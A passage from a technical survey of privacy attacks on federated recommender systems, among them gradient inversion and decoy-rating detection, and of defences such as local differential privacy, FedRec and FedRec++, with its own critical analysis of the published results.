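Users with few interactions were more exposed. Yuan and colleagues sorted the users of MovieLens and Steam into 20 groups by number of interactions, and the attack scored higher on users with fewer interactions, especially with Fed-LightGCN. They suggest that users with more interactions have more complicated private embeddings in Fed-LightGCN, which makes their uploads harder to imitate. With both systems, however, the attack scored lower on Amazon customers than on Steam players, even though Amazon customers have far fewer interactions. The number of interactions therefore can't be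 the whole explanation, and the comparison within each dataset is better evidence of its effect than the comparison between datasets.

### Searching for the labels with gradients

The server could calculate how a small change to each guessed label would alter the simulated upload and adjust all the labels at once, which wastes less information than trying random labels. This method is called gradient inversion or gradient matching. Like the generator attack of Zhang and Song, it simulates the device's training on a guess, compares the result with the real upload, and changes the guess to shrink the difference.

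Most work on gradient inversion has concerned images. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) describes reconstructing individual images from a gradient averaged over up to 100 of them. Critics have replied that such attacks succeed only under favourable conditions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise their main objections, that the attacks need small batches and prior knowledge of what the users' data look like.

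These objections are weaker for recommenders. An image has thousands of unknown pixel values, while each item in an upload has one unknown label that is either 0 or 1. The server also prepared the items, so it already has everything in the training data except the labels.

The main obstacle is that the server does not have the user embedding. If the labels can take any value, a single step of matrix factorisation gives the server one fewer equation than there are unknowns, and many wrong guesses match the upload as well as the right one. Deng and colleagues report that the extra uploads in their method, MGradInv, reduced reconstruction errors and kept the search from settling on a wrong local optimum.

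Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr (2025), in *RAIFLE*, obtained much higher scores from a single upload. Their attack treats each label as continuous, so that the server can calculate derivatives, and searches for the labels and the user embedding together. They tested it on the neural system that Yuan and colleagues had attacked, with the same embedding length, network layers and sampling ratio. F1 was 0.983 on MovieLens and 0.923 on Steam, compared with 0.593 and 0.671 for the shadow-model attack.

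They explain the result by the form of the upload: a device sends a separate embedding for every item, so each label leaves its own trace of 64 numbers. The attack worked with the item embeddings alone, without the network's weights. On Steam, it ranked the median user's labels perfectly, but the scores varied widely between users, which suggests that it failed badly on a small minority.

The comparison between the two attacks is not quite fair. Pham and colleagues took the shadow-model scores from the earlier paper rather than running that attack themselves, and their version of the Steam data has 12,393 users with about ten interactions each, compared with 3,753 users with 31 each in the earlier paper. They also gave each simulated user a freshly randomised model, which corresponds to the start of training, when Deng and colleagues found inversion most effective. The gap on MovieLens is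 still too large for these differences alone to explain. An attack that uses derivatives probably extracts much more from the same upload, so defences tested only against the shadow-model attack should be re-examined.

### Altering the items to expose the choices

Pham and colleagues designed RAIFLE mainly for a server that alters the items it sends out. They did not alter the items in their attack on the recommender, where unaltered items already gave almost perfect results. Altering items matters for systems that upload only the weights of a shared model, which combine the contributions of all the items.

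Pham and colleagues give the example of online learning to rank, in which devices train a search engine's ranking model on users' clicks. Each search result has a list of numerical features, and in a linear model the gradient for each weight is the sum, over all the results, of the residual times the feature attached to that weight. In an attack they call fingerprinting, the server sets one feature to zero for every result except one. The gradient for that feature's weight then depends only on that result and shows whether the user clicked on it.

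Users could easily spot a list full of zeros, so the researchers also replaced the features with random noise. This gives each result distinctive numbers, which makes its effect on the weights easier to separate from the effects of the others. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random clicked item higher than a random unclicked one; guessing gives 0.5. On Microsoft search data with 136 features, using a small neural ranker and 48 queries per upload, ordinary gradient inversion had an AUC of 0.50, and altering the features raised it to 0.91.

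The server must control almost all the features for this attack to work. When it could alter only half of them in the same setting, the AUC fell back to 0.50. Altered features also make the ranking model worse, although the server could limit the damage by attacking a few users at a time or discarding their updates. In image recommenders, the server can make the alterations less visible by changing the pixels slightly so that the device extracts the features the server wants. The gain there was smaller, because inversion already worked well without alterations in most of those tests.

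### Attacks that use other users' data

Newer attacks combine one user's upload with what the attacker has learnt about others. CiCo-MIA, described by He and colleagues, uses interactions from several devices to build a shadow recommender and tries to separate the effect of a particular interaction from the effects of shared taste and popularity. They call it effective against noise because it kept about 30 per cent of its original performance. That is weak evidence, because random guessing would score about a third of the F1 that the shadow-model attack reached on Fed-NCF with MovieLens.

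*FedCRF* (2026) reports tests of a similarity-based attack on intercepted item embeddings. To infer who chose an item, the attacker finds the items with the most similar embeddings and predicts that the people who chose them also chose it. The attack grew weaker as it drew on more of the similar items, and its success varied between datasets, depending on how many users similar items share. The attacker must already know who chose the similar items, so this method can only extend a partial leak. A user who protects only a few sensitive items may therefore still reveal them through harmless ones.

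### Local differential privacy

The most common defence that needs little computation is to add random noise to the upload before it leaves the device. Differential privacy quantifies the protection this noise gives. In the ordinary version, a trusted party collects the raw data and adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each device randomises its own message, so the user need not trust the server.

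Minto, Haller and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering With Implicit Feedback*, give the standard definition. A randomised method satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any message Y,

Pr[x produces Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[x′ produces Y]

With ε = 0, the message carries no information about the data. With ε = 1, no message is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one history as under another. Gaussian noise can satisfy only a looser version, which allows a small extra probability δ.

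The definition limits how well any possible attack can do. He and colleagues note that an attacker's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1, an attacker that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the unchosen items as chosen can correctly identify at most about 14 per cent of the chosen ones. At ε = 20, e^ε is about 485 million, so the definition no longer rules out anything of practical interest.

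To achieve a given ε, a device first has to clip its update, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed limit, and then add noise in proportion to that limit. Without the limit, two users' updates could differ by more than any fixed amount of noise could mask, so no finite ε would apply.

### Noise against the shadow-model attack

Yuan and colleagues tested their attack on devices that add Gaussian noise to the uploaded item embeddings. They call this local differential privacy, but they did not clip the updates or state a value for ε. Their results therefore measure how noise affects this attack and do not support any privacy guarantee.

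Each cell in the table gives the attack's F1, followed by the hit rate, which is the share of users whose held-out test item appears in the top ten recommendations.

| System and dataset | No noise | Noise scale 0.01 | Noise scale 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.12 |
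| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.31 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.51 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.16 |

Yuan et al. concluded that noise stops the attack only by ruining the recommendations. This is true of Fed-NCF. On MovieLens, the noise that lowered the attack's F1 to 0.25 also cut the hit rate by more than half. He et al. repeat the conclusion, citing only a 67 per cent fall in the attack's effectiveness for a 65 per cent fall in accuracy. This is close to the result for Fed-NCF on Steam, where noise harmed recommendations the most of the six cases.

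Fed-LightGCN tolerated noise much better. On Steam, noise of scale 0.01 cut the attack's F1 from 0.60 to 0.34 and left the hit rate almost unchanged. On Amazon, the larger amount of noise reduced the attack to about the level of guessing and lowered the number of hits by 13 per cent.

However, a low F1 here may reflect a weak attack more than a lack of information in the data, as a rough calculation for a simpler model suggests. The devices used the Adam optimiser, which changes each entry by about the learning rate at each step, so 20 steps at a rate of 0.001 move an entry by about 0.02. If the model scored items by u · v, each of the 64 entries for a chosen item would move by about 0.02, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of u. The entries for a negative sample would move the opposite way. Multiplying each change by the sign of the matching entry of u and adding the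 results would give about 1.28 for a chosen item and −1.28 for a negative sample.

Noise of scale 0.01 on each entry would change these totals by only about 0.08, so a server could estimate the signs of u from all the rows together and apply the sign test almost without error. Noise of scale 0.1 would change the totals by about 0.8, which would cause some mistakes and make the signs of u much harder to estimate. These numbers do not apply directly to Yuan's two systems, because their neural scoring makes the rows less regular. But an attack that adds up weak evidence across entries should withstand more noise than one that measures plain distance.

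Repeated uploads further weaken the protection that noise gives, as they did in London's analysis. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds of training. *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that earlier research had shown noise to work mainly against attacks on a single training step.

### Calibrated noise

Pham and colleagues tested Gaussian noise against their own attack, calibrating the noise to each stated ε with δ set to 10⁻⁸. The table shows the attack's mean AUC on the neural recommender. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

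| ε | MovieLens | Steam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At ε = 20 the attack did about as well as guessing, although the formal limit on an attacker's success is practically useless at that level. The limit assumes the worst case and an ideal attacker, so actual protection against this attack can be much stronger. But a user who relies on that extra protection is assuming that nobody will find a better attack. At ε = 500, which Pham and colleagues describe as typical of research and applications, the attack still worked well on the Steam dataset.

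They did not measure how this noise affected the recommendations. In their search-ranking test, the noise lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for a linear model from 0.315 to 0.298 at ε = 100 and to 0.228 at ε = 1. A neural ranker's score fell from 0.282 to 0.228 even at ε = 500. *FedAU2* (2025) warns that in recommenders where each device holds a single user's data, defences against gradient reconstruction can reduce accuracy and even hinder convergence.

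Minto and colleagues, most of them at the browser company Brave, designed a system that uses the Helsinki form of matrix factorisation, in which every item has a gradient. Each device uploads a few randomised bits instead of the gradients themselves. It produces each bit as follows.

1. It picks one item and one entry of that item's gradient, entirely at random.
2. It clips the entry to the range from −1 to 1. Call the result g.
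3. It sends a 1 with probability (g(e^ε − 1) + e^ε + 1) / (2e^ε + 2), and otherwise a 0.

With ε = 1, the probability that the output bit is 1 is 73 per cent for a gradient entry of 1, 50 per cent for an entry of 0 and 27 per cent for an entry of −1. The ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities is e, as the definition requires. The server learns almost nothing about a user from a single bit, but the average over many users approaches the true average gradient. The method also hides which items the user rated, because the choice of item does not depend on the user's data.

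One bit per round was too little for the model to learn from, so Minto and colleagues let each device send k bits, which raises the privacy loss per round from ε to kε. They added a proxy network that removes IP addresses and shuffles the bits from all users, so that the server cannot link a user's messages within or between rounds. This helps only if the proxy's operator does not collude with the server. If the server could link the messages, the privacy loss would also add up across rounds.

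On MovieLens data with 50,000 users and 5,000 films, the hit rate reached 0.68, and it stayed above 0.5 on the full set of 75,040 users and 9,781 films. These hit rates are not comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues, who used different data and models. Minto and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than 60 interactions, so their results leave out the light users, whom the shadow-model attack exposes most. The results also depend on having enough users for the noise to average out, so a small service would get much less from the same method.

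Newer systems still add noise. In *Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (2026), the device swaps items for similar ones, adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that a language model computes from their descriptions, and uploads the result. The paper puts the chance of identifying the original item at no more than 1/k, where k is the average number of close neighbours. But an item's neighbours are about the same subject, so the server would still learn that a user had bought a book on divorce, even if it could not tell which of ten such books it was.

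### Penalising changes to the item embeddings

As an alternative to noise, Yuan and colleagues proposed making the uploads less informative during training. The device adds a penalty to its training objective:

loss = recommendation loss + μ‖new item embeddings − item embeddings received‖

A larger μ keeps the item embeddings closer to the ones the server sent out, which is meant to make the private user embedding learn more of the user's taste. Yuan and colleagues had noticed that user embeddings change more in Fed-LightGCN than in Fed-NCF, and thought this might explain why Fed-LightGCN resisted their attack better.

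Their results do not support their claim that the penalty reduced the attack to the level of random guessing in all cases. Each cell again gives F1 and then the hit rate.

| System and dataset | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.7 | μ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.35 |
| Fed-NCF, Steam | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
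| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.39 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.16 |

With Fed-NCF on Amazon, the attack's F1 never fell below 0.30, compared with 0.20 for guessing. With Fed-LightGCN on the same data, the attack improved as the penalty μ increased, so choosing a large μ does not ensure privacy. With Fed-LightGCN on Steam, the attack fell to about the level of guessing only at μ = 1, where the hit rate was a fifth lower. Noise of scale 0.01 worked better there than μ = 0.7, giving a lower F1 and a far higher hit rate.

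For Fed-NCF, the penalty reduced recommendation accuracy much less than noise did. On MovieLens it reduced the attack almost to guessing with hardly any loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues measure the advantage by dividing the change in the attack's F1 by the change in hit rate, and obtain 71 for the penalty against 1.7 for noise. But they use the absolute change in hit rate, so the formula counts a slight rise on MovieLens, from 0.369 to 0.374, as a small loss. Because this change is so small, the ratio is huge and would change greatly with a slightly different test. For Amazon, the ratio of 69 comes from a setting in which the attack's F1 was still 0.31.

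The proposed explanation also fits some datasets better than others. With Fed-NCF on MovieLens, a penalty of 1 increased the average change in the user embeddings about elevenfold, as the explanation predicts. On Amazon, the item embeddings changed far less with the penalty, but the change in the user embeddings stayed the same, so the private part of the model does not seem to have taken over the learning.

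A penalty adds no randomness and doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that local differential privacy does. Shrinking a change doesn't hide its direction, and a server that receives exact numbers can scale them back up. With μ = 1, Pham and colleagues' attack on Fed-NCF uploads reached an F1 of 0.38 on MovieLens and 0.32 on Steam, compared with 0.21 on each for the shadow-model attack. The penalty still removed most of the leak, since their attack scored above 0.9 on both datasets without it.

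## Fake ratings for items the user never rated

With explicit ratings, an upload reveals which items the user has rated, even if the device adds noise to every number in it. To hide these items, the device can also upload gradients for decoy items, which the user has never rated. It makes up a virtual rating for each decoy and computes the gradient as it would for a real rating. Decoys need no cryptography and little bandwidth, but they protect the user only if the server cannot distinguish decoys from rated items.

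### FedRec

In 2020, Lin, Liang and colleagues proposed the standard version of this defence in *FedRec*. They rejected the Helsinki approach of treating every unrated item as a 0, because with explicit ratings it would bias the model towards low predictions and require a row for every item. In each round, the device does the following:

1. It draws unrated items at random, ρ times as many as the user has rated. Lin and colleagues tested ρ = 1, 2 and 3.
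2. It gives each of these decoys a virtual rating.
3. It computes the gradients for the rated items and the decoys.
4. It uploads all the gradients together.

There are two ways to set the virtual rating. User averaging gives every decoy the mean of the user's real ratings. Hybrid filling uses the mean for the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds and then switches to the model's own prediction for each decoy. The device trains the user embedding for a few extra steps before making these predictions.

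Lin and colleagues tested both methods on two MovieLens datasets, one with 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films and the other with a million ratings. They measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical gap in stars between predicted and true ratings. With user averaging, the error grew as ρ increased, because each fake rating pulls the model's prediction for an unseen film towards the user's mean. Hybrid filling increased the error much less. At ρ = 3, it raised the basic model's RMSE by less than 0.1 per cent on the smaller dataset and by 0.8 per cent on the larger one.

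### How much perfect decoys would hide

If the server could not tell decoys from rated items, the probability that an uploaded item was a rated one would be 1/(1 + ρ), which is 50 per cent at ρ = 1 and 25 per cent at ρ = 3. The upload would still reveal a good deal. An average user in the smaller MovieLens dataset has rated 106 of the 1,682 films, or 6.3 per cent, so at ρ = 3 a film in the upload is four times as likely to be one the user has rated as a film picked at random. The server also learns that the user has not rated any of the 1,258 films missing from the upload.

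The figure of 25 per cent is an average over all uploaded films, and the server can guess more accurately if it knows which films are popular. At ρ = 3, an unrated film has about a 20 per cent chance of being drawn as a decoy. If half of all users have rated a film that appears in an upload, there is about an 83 per cent chance that this user has rated it, compared with about 5 per cent for a film that only 1 per cent of users have rated. Random decoys therefore hide rare choices, which are usually more revealing, better than common ones.

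### Comparing uploads across rounds

FedRec draws new decoys in every round, but the rated items stay the same. A server that keeps a user's uploads can list the items that appear in all of them. With 106 rated films and ρ = 3, the device draws 318 decoys from 1,576 unrated films, so each unrated film has a 0.20 probability of appearing in a given round. The chance that it appears in all of three rounds is 0.20³, or about 0.8 per cent. The table shows the expected number of decoys left after each comparison, for users with different numbers of ratings.

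| Films rated (of 1,682) | Decoys in one upload | Left after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 106 | 318 | 64 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 1,123 | 1,051 | 921 |

After five rounds, the server can narrow an average user's films down to the ones they rated plus perhaps one decoy. For a user with 20 ratings, two rounds are nearly enough. Very active users are safer because their decoys cover almost the whole catalogue in each round, but even they would have only about two decoys left after the 100 rounds that Lin and colleagues ran. The rounds need not be consecutive, and the server does not need to look at the gradients.

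This attack was known before FedRec appeared. Jiang, Li and Lin (2019), in *Towards a more reliable privacy-preserving recommender system*, called it the average attack and designed their system to resist it.

One simple fix is for the device to draw its decoys once and keep them, so that comparing rounds doesn't expose any of them. But when the user rates another film, the device has to add ρ new decoys in the same round, or the new film will stand out. Keeping the decoys also concentrates the damage to the model, because the same films receive the user's fake ratings throughout training.

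### Randomised response

Jiang and colleagues combined a fixed choice of decoys with a random one. Their two-stage system, SDCF (secure distributed collaborative filtering), uses randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer at random so that no single answer proves anything.

1. Before training, the device makes a permanently altered copy of the user's list of rated items. For each item in the catalogue, it flips a fair coin with probability f to decide whether the item goes on the list. Otherwise it records the truth.
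2. In each round, the device uploads a gradient for each item on the altered list with probability q, and for each other item with a lower probability p.

The server can recover the altered list by averaging over many rounds, but it can't recover the true one. Unlike FedRec, SDCF also leaves out some of the items the user has rated, so an item's absence doesn't prove that the user never rated it.

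The first stage satisfies differential privacy with

ε = 2h ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

where h is the number of items the user has rated. This ε covers the whole rated set rather than a single item, which makes it very demanding. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the weakest setting had ε = 4 for a single round and ε = 8 for the altered list. For a user with 106 ratings, ε = 8 requires f = 0.98, so coin flips decide 98 per cent of the entries. The altered list then contains about 827 of the 1,682 films, of which the user has rated about 54. That is 6.5 per cent, hardly more than the 6.3 per cent in the catalogue as a whole.

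This protects the rated set strongly but leaves very little real data in the uploads. Jiang and colleagues set p and q so that each user sends as many gradients as the average user has ratings. For the same user, only about 7 of 106 uploaded gradients would come from real ratings. Tightening the per-round ε from 4 to 0.0625 made little difference to the error, probably because the uploads were already almost random at ε = 4. The devices still fitted their private user embeddings to real ratings, which may be why Jiang and colleagues found accuracy close to the ordinary model's at the mildest settings. When the task was only to predict which items a user would rate, SDCF lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 on three datasets.

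SDCF also disguises the size of the decoys' gradients. The device measures the mean and spread of the user's real residuals and draws a fake residual for each decoy from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. It draws a new one each time, but a real item's residual always comes from the same rating, so a server that could read the residuals could separate the two kinds of item by watching them over several rounds. The noise that SDCF adds prevents this. Its variance equals the learning rate, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at the start of training on the smaller MovieLens dataset. For a residual of 1 and a user embedding entry of 1, the noise is typically about 450 times as large as the signal. Jiang and colleagues added the noise because they noticed that the server could otherwise work out the user embedding from the common factor in its gradients. Chai and colleagues later used this weakness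 to recover ratings.

### Decoding the virtual ratings

FedRec adds no noise, so the algebra that recovers real ratings from plain gradients also recovers virtual ones. The recovery is exact for the batch version of FedRec, in which the device computes all its rows from one user embedding, and approximate for the stochastic version, in which the user embedding changes slightly between rows.

Virtual ratings set by user averaging are easy to spot. If the user in the running example had given item 1 five stars instead of four, the ratings would be 5, 3 and 2, with a mean of 3.33. With ρ = 1 and items 4, 5 and 6 as decoys, the upload would decode as follows.

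| Item | Status | Prediction | Residual | Decoded rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rated | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 | Rated | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Rated | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Decoy | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | Decoy | 3 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 6 | Decoy | −0.1 | 3.43 | 3.33 |

Users can give only whole stars, so items 4, 5 and 6, with their ratings of 3.33, must be decoys. Among users with 106 whole-star ratings, only about one in a hundred has a mean that is a whole number. Even then, the decoys could be confused only with films the user had given that same rating. If the mean were exactly 4, for example, every film rated 1, 2, 3 or 5 would still be exposed.

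The decoys also make decoding easier. In the earlier notation, an item's rating is s/a + ta, where the server can compute s and t but does not yet know a. Since the decoys all have the same rating, their values of s and t lie on a straight line with slope −a². In the example, the points (1, 2.33), (3, 0.33) and (−0.1, 3.43) lie on a line with slope −1, so a = 1. The server needs only one upload and does not have to search for whole numbers.

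Under hybrid filling, most rounds use predictions instead. A decoy's residual is then the difference between two predictions, one from the user embedding after extra training and one from the embedding used for the upload. The two embeddings become very similar as training converges, which took about 20 of the 100 rounds in the tests by Lin and colleagues. If they are (1.05, 2.04) and (1, 2), the decoy residual for item 5 is only 0.09. Real residuals remain much larger because no model predicts everyone's ratings exactly. The RMSE on held-out ratings was about 0.94 stars on the smaller dataset. If real residuals followed a normal curve with that spread, only about one in twelve would be within 0.1 of zero. Residuals on the training data are somewhat smaller, so a server that treated every residual within 0.1 of zero as a decoy would miss more of the rated items than that.

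The server can check its guesses by decoding the ratings. It looks for the value of a that gives the most items whole-star ratings, and the decoys then decode to fractional values such as 3.09. A decoy's decoded rating also drifts from round to round as the model changes, while a real rating stays the same. Both tests would still work if the decoys stayed the same throughout training.

Hybrid filling does little harm to the model because its decoys have small gradients, but those small gradients also make the decoys recognisable. Keeping both the decoys and their virtual ratings fixed, and drawing those ratings from the user's own whole-star ratings, would disguise them better. The server could then no longer find the decoys by comparing rounds or looking for fractional ratings. However, the virtual ratings would be wrong more often, and the model would learn from them. The server could also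 still look for statistical clues, such as a rating that fits badly with the user's other tastes.

Sun and colleagues point out that fake ratings do not change the gradients of rated items, so a curious server can still infer the real ratings from those gradients. Lin and colleagues measured prediction error and ran no attacks, so their experiments do not show how well fake ratings protect privacy.

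### Denoising users in FedRec++

*FedRec++* (Liang, Pan and Ming, 2021) was designed to remove the loss of accuracy. The server selects some users as denoisers. Every other user uploads real and decoy gradients to the server, as in FedRec, and sends a copy of the decoy gradients to one denoiser. The denoisers add up the decoy gradients they receive and send the totals to the server, which subtracts them.

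Let g(u, i) be the gradient that user u computes for item i. For each item, the calculation is as follows.

1. The server adds up the gradients from all ordinary users:
 A(i) = Σ g(u, i)
2. Denoiser d adds up the decoy gradients it has received for the item. If d has rated the item, d subtracts its own real gradient:
 N(d, i) = Σ decoy gradients − g(d, i)
3. The server subtracts the denoisers' totals:
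 G(i) = A(i) − Σ N(d, i)
4. The server divides G(i) by the number of users who really rated the item, and uses the result to update the item embedding. To allow this, each denoiser also reports how many decoy gradients it received for the item.

Suppose one user uploads the gradient (2, 4) for a decoy, another uploads (1, −1) for a real rating of the same item, and the denoiser's own real gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The server's total is (3, 3). The denoiser sends (2, 4) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 3.5). The server subtracts this from its total, which leaves (1.5, −0.5), the sum of the two real gradients. The denoiser's gradient reaches the model without a separate upload.

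Liang and colleagues tested the method on the two MovieLens datasets and on a dense subset of the Netflix data containing 7.9 million ratings of 5,000 popular films by 5,000 active users. The table gives the RMSE.

| Dataset | No decoys | FedRec, ρ = 1 | FedRec, ρ = 3 | FedRec++, ρ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 0.9424 | 0.9432 | 0.9431 | 0.9421 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.9106 | 0.9129 | 0.9178 | 0.9109 |
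| Netflix, 7.9 million ratings | 0.9090 | 0.9102 | 0.9110 | 0.9090 |

The correction works as the equations predict, and the small remaining differences are well within the variation between test runs. But the decoys had added little error to remove. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, their effect was far smaller than the variation between runs. The correction mattered more when only a fifth of users took part in training, because FedRec's error then rose quickly with ρ.

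The extra traffic for ordinary users is modest. On the smaller MovieLens dataset with ρ = 1, an ordinary user sends about 255 vectors per round instead of 170, at 80 bytes each. Liang and colleagues put the average extra traffic per user over 100 rounds at no more than 1.4 MB on that dataset, 2.2 MB on the larger MovieLens dataset and 15.8 MB on Netflix. Denoisers handle far more than these averages. The accuracy results above come from runs with a single denoiser. With ρ = 1, that denoiser would handle 804,058 vectors per round on the larger MovieLens dataset, or about 6.4 GB over all of training, and about 51 GB on Netflix. Making a quarter of the users denoisers reduces the load on each to 903 vectors per round on the larger MovieLens dataset and 7,309 on Netflix.

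### Collusion between the server and the denoisers

Liang and colleagues claim that FedRec++ hides which items a user rated even if the server colludes with the denoisers. They argue that the decoy gradients arrive without a user ID, so a denoiser cannot tell the server whose they are.

The claim is wrong, because the forwarded gradients are exact copies of gradients the server already has. Each gradient is a list of 20 numbers, and two users are very unlikely to produce the same list for the same item. If a denoiser gives the server a gradient for item 4, the server can find the identical gradient among the uploads for that item and identify the user who sent it. The match reveals that item 4 is a decoy for that user. Once the server has matched all of a user's decoys, the remaining items are the ones the user rated. If there is only one denoiser, its cooperation with the server exposes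 the rated items of every ordinary user.

With many denoisers, the server may not need anyone's cooperation to identify decoys. If a quarter of the users are denoisers, each serves three ordinary users on average. On the smaller MovieLens dataset with ρ = 1, an average user has about 85 ratings in the training data and so draws about 85 decoys from some 1,600 films. Three users rarely draw the same film, so when a denoiser receives any decoy gradients for a film, it receives exactly one about 95 per cent of the time. Unless the denoiser has also rated the film, its total for that film is a copy of one user's decoy gradient, and the server can match the two directly.

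The denoisers are exposed too. A denoiser's own gradient for a film is hidden only if one of its users has drawn that film as a decoy, which in this example is true of about 15 per cent of the films it has rated. For the rest, the denoiser reports that it received no decoys but still sends a non-zero total, which is its own real gradient with the sign reversed. Liang and colleagues recognised this problem only for the case where denoisers outnumber ordinary users. Using fewer denoisers mixes more gradients into each total, but brings back the heavy load on individual devices and makes each denoiser more useful to a colluding server.

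### Decoys chosen by similarity

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticised FedRec for its noise and FedRec++ for its extra communication, which they said could leak information. In their method, *FedRec+*, the device compares items using features that an encoder computes from the item embeddings. It chooses the unrated items most similar to the rated ones as decoys, and bases their virtual ratings on the user's ratings of those similar items. For example, a user who gave one space film five stars might well give another the same rating.

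This choice should make some of the attacks harder. The most similar items change slowly, so the decoys will often be the same from one round to the next. If the device copies whole-star ratings from the similar items, the decoys will also decode to whole stars. But similar decoys do not hide what the user is interested in. The 2026 system for language-model recommenders, which swaps items for similar ones, has the same weakness.

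Wang and colleagues report that FedRec+ lowered the RMSE from FedRec's 1.318 to 1.171 on the smaller MovieLens dataset and from 1.118 to 1.101 on the larger one. These results are weak evidence that the new decoys help. Lin and colleagues had reported errors of about 0.94 and 0.92 for FedRec on the same datasets, so Wang and colleagues' version of FedRec performed unusually badly, and even FedRec+ had higher errors than Lin and colleagues reported for FedRec. FedRec+ also changes how the server weights each user's contribution, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this change from that of the decoys.

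### Decoys in graph models

*FedGNN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a graph neural network in which each device sends random gradients for a sample of items the user has not interacted with, and adds noise to all the gradients under local differential privacy. It uses these fake gradients because encryption alone would hide the rated items only if each device stored and uploaded embeddings for the entire catalogue.

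LP-GCN, a later system described in *Lossless and Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolution Network for Federated Item Recommendation*, keeps the decoys out of the model altogether.

1. All the devices share a secret key that the server does not have.
2. Before training, each device chooses a fixed set of virtual items. It encrypts the IDs of its real and virtual items with the shared key and sends them to the server. The same item always produces the same ciphertext, so the server can see which users have items in common without seeing which items they are.
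3. For each item, one device computes the embedding by combining those of the users who chose it. It asks the other devices, in encrypted messages, whether their users really chose the item, and leaves out those for whom it is virtual.

Because the virtual items never change, comparing rounds does not reveal them. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, LP-GCN's top 20 recommendations included 19.4 per cent of users' held-out items. Those of FedPerGNN, a successor of FedGNN that also uses decoys and noise, included 16.6 per cent. The noise accounts for only part of this gap, because FedPerGNN also uses less of the graph. Sending users' embeddings to the devices that compute items used an average of 20 to 34 KB per user per round on three datasets.

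The server may still be able to recognise the virtual items. The version of LP-GCN in this comparison has a second set of item embeddings, and it builds each user embedding by summing and scaling those of the items the user chose. By the chain rule, all the chosen items then have the same gradient, but the device sends random values for the virtual ones. A server could therefore pick out the real items by looking for the repeated vector, although it would have only their encrypted IDs. The random values would also enter the training of the second set of embeddings. The experiment that confirmed an exact match with centralised training used a simpler version without this second set.

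The shared key is a more serious problem. Every user has it, so the server could get it by colluding with just one of them. The designers' argument that a server colluding with a few users could identify only some of the virtual items does not account for the key. With it, the server could decrypt everyone's item IDs, and also their user embeddings, which pass through the server under the same key. In the version described above, each initial user embedding is a scaled sum of vectors that the server already has. An average Gowalla user has about 34 items and each embedding has 64 numbers, so unless there are many virtual items, the server could solve for the items that make up the sum.

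### Hybrid filling in a 2025 model

Designers still use FedRec's original method. *Federated Latent Factor Model for Bias-Aware Recommendation with Privacy-Preserving* (Gao, Ran and Chen, 2025) combines unchanged hybrid filling with a model that allows for generous and strict raters. The model predicts a rating by adding two numbers, known as biases, to u · v, one for the user's general tendency and one for the item's. On the larger MovieLens dataset, its average error was 0.664 stars, compared with 0.687 for FedRec and 0.710 for FedRec++. FedRec++ also did worse than FedRec on one of the two other datasets. This is surprising, since FedRec++ is supposed only to remove FedRec's noise, and may be due to differences in tuning. Gao and colleagues let ρ range from 0 to 3 and do not report which value they used for each result, so some of the figures may come from runs without decoys.

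The item biases make the decoys easier to detect. The device uploads a gradient for each item's bias, which equals the residual apart from known constants and the regularisation term. The server can read every residual from these gradients without first working out the length of the user embedding. Dividing an item's row by its residual then gives the user embedding. In this model, hybrid filling switches from the user's average to predictions after ten rounds, and from then on the decoys should stand out because their residuals are close to zero.

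## Encrypting gradients so that the server can add but not read them

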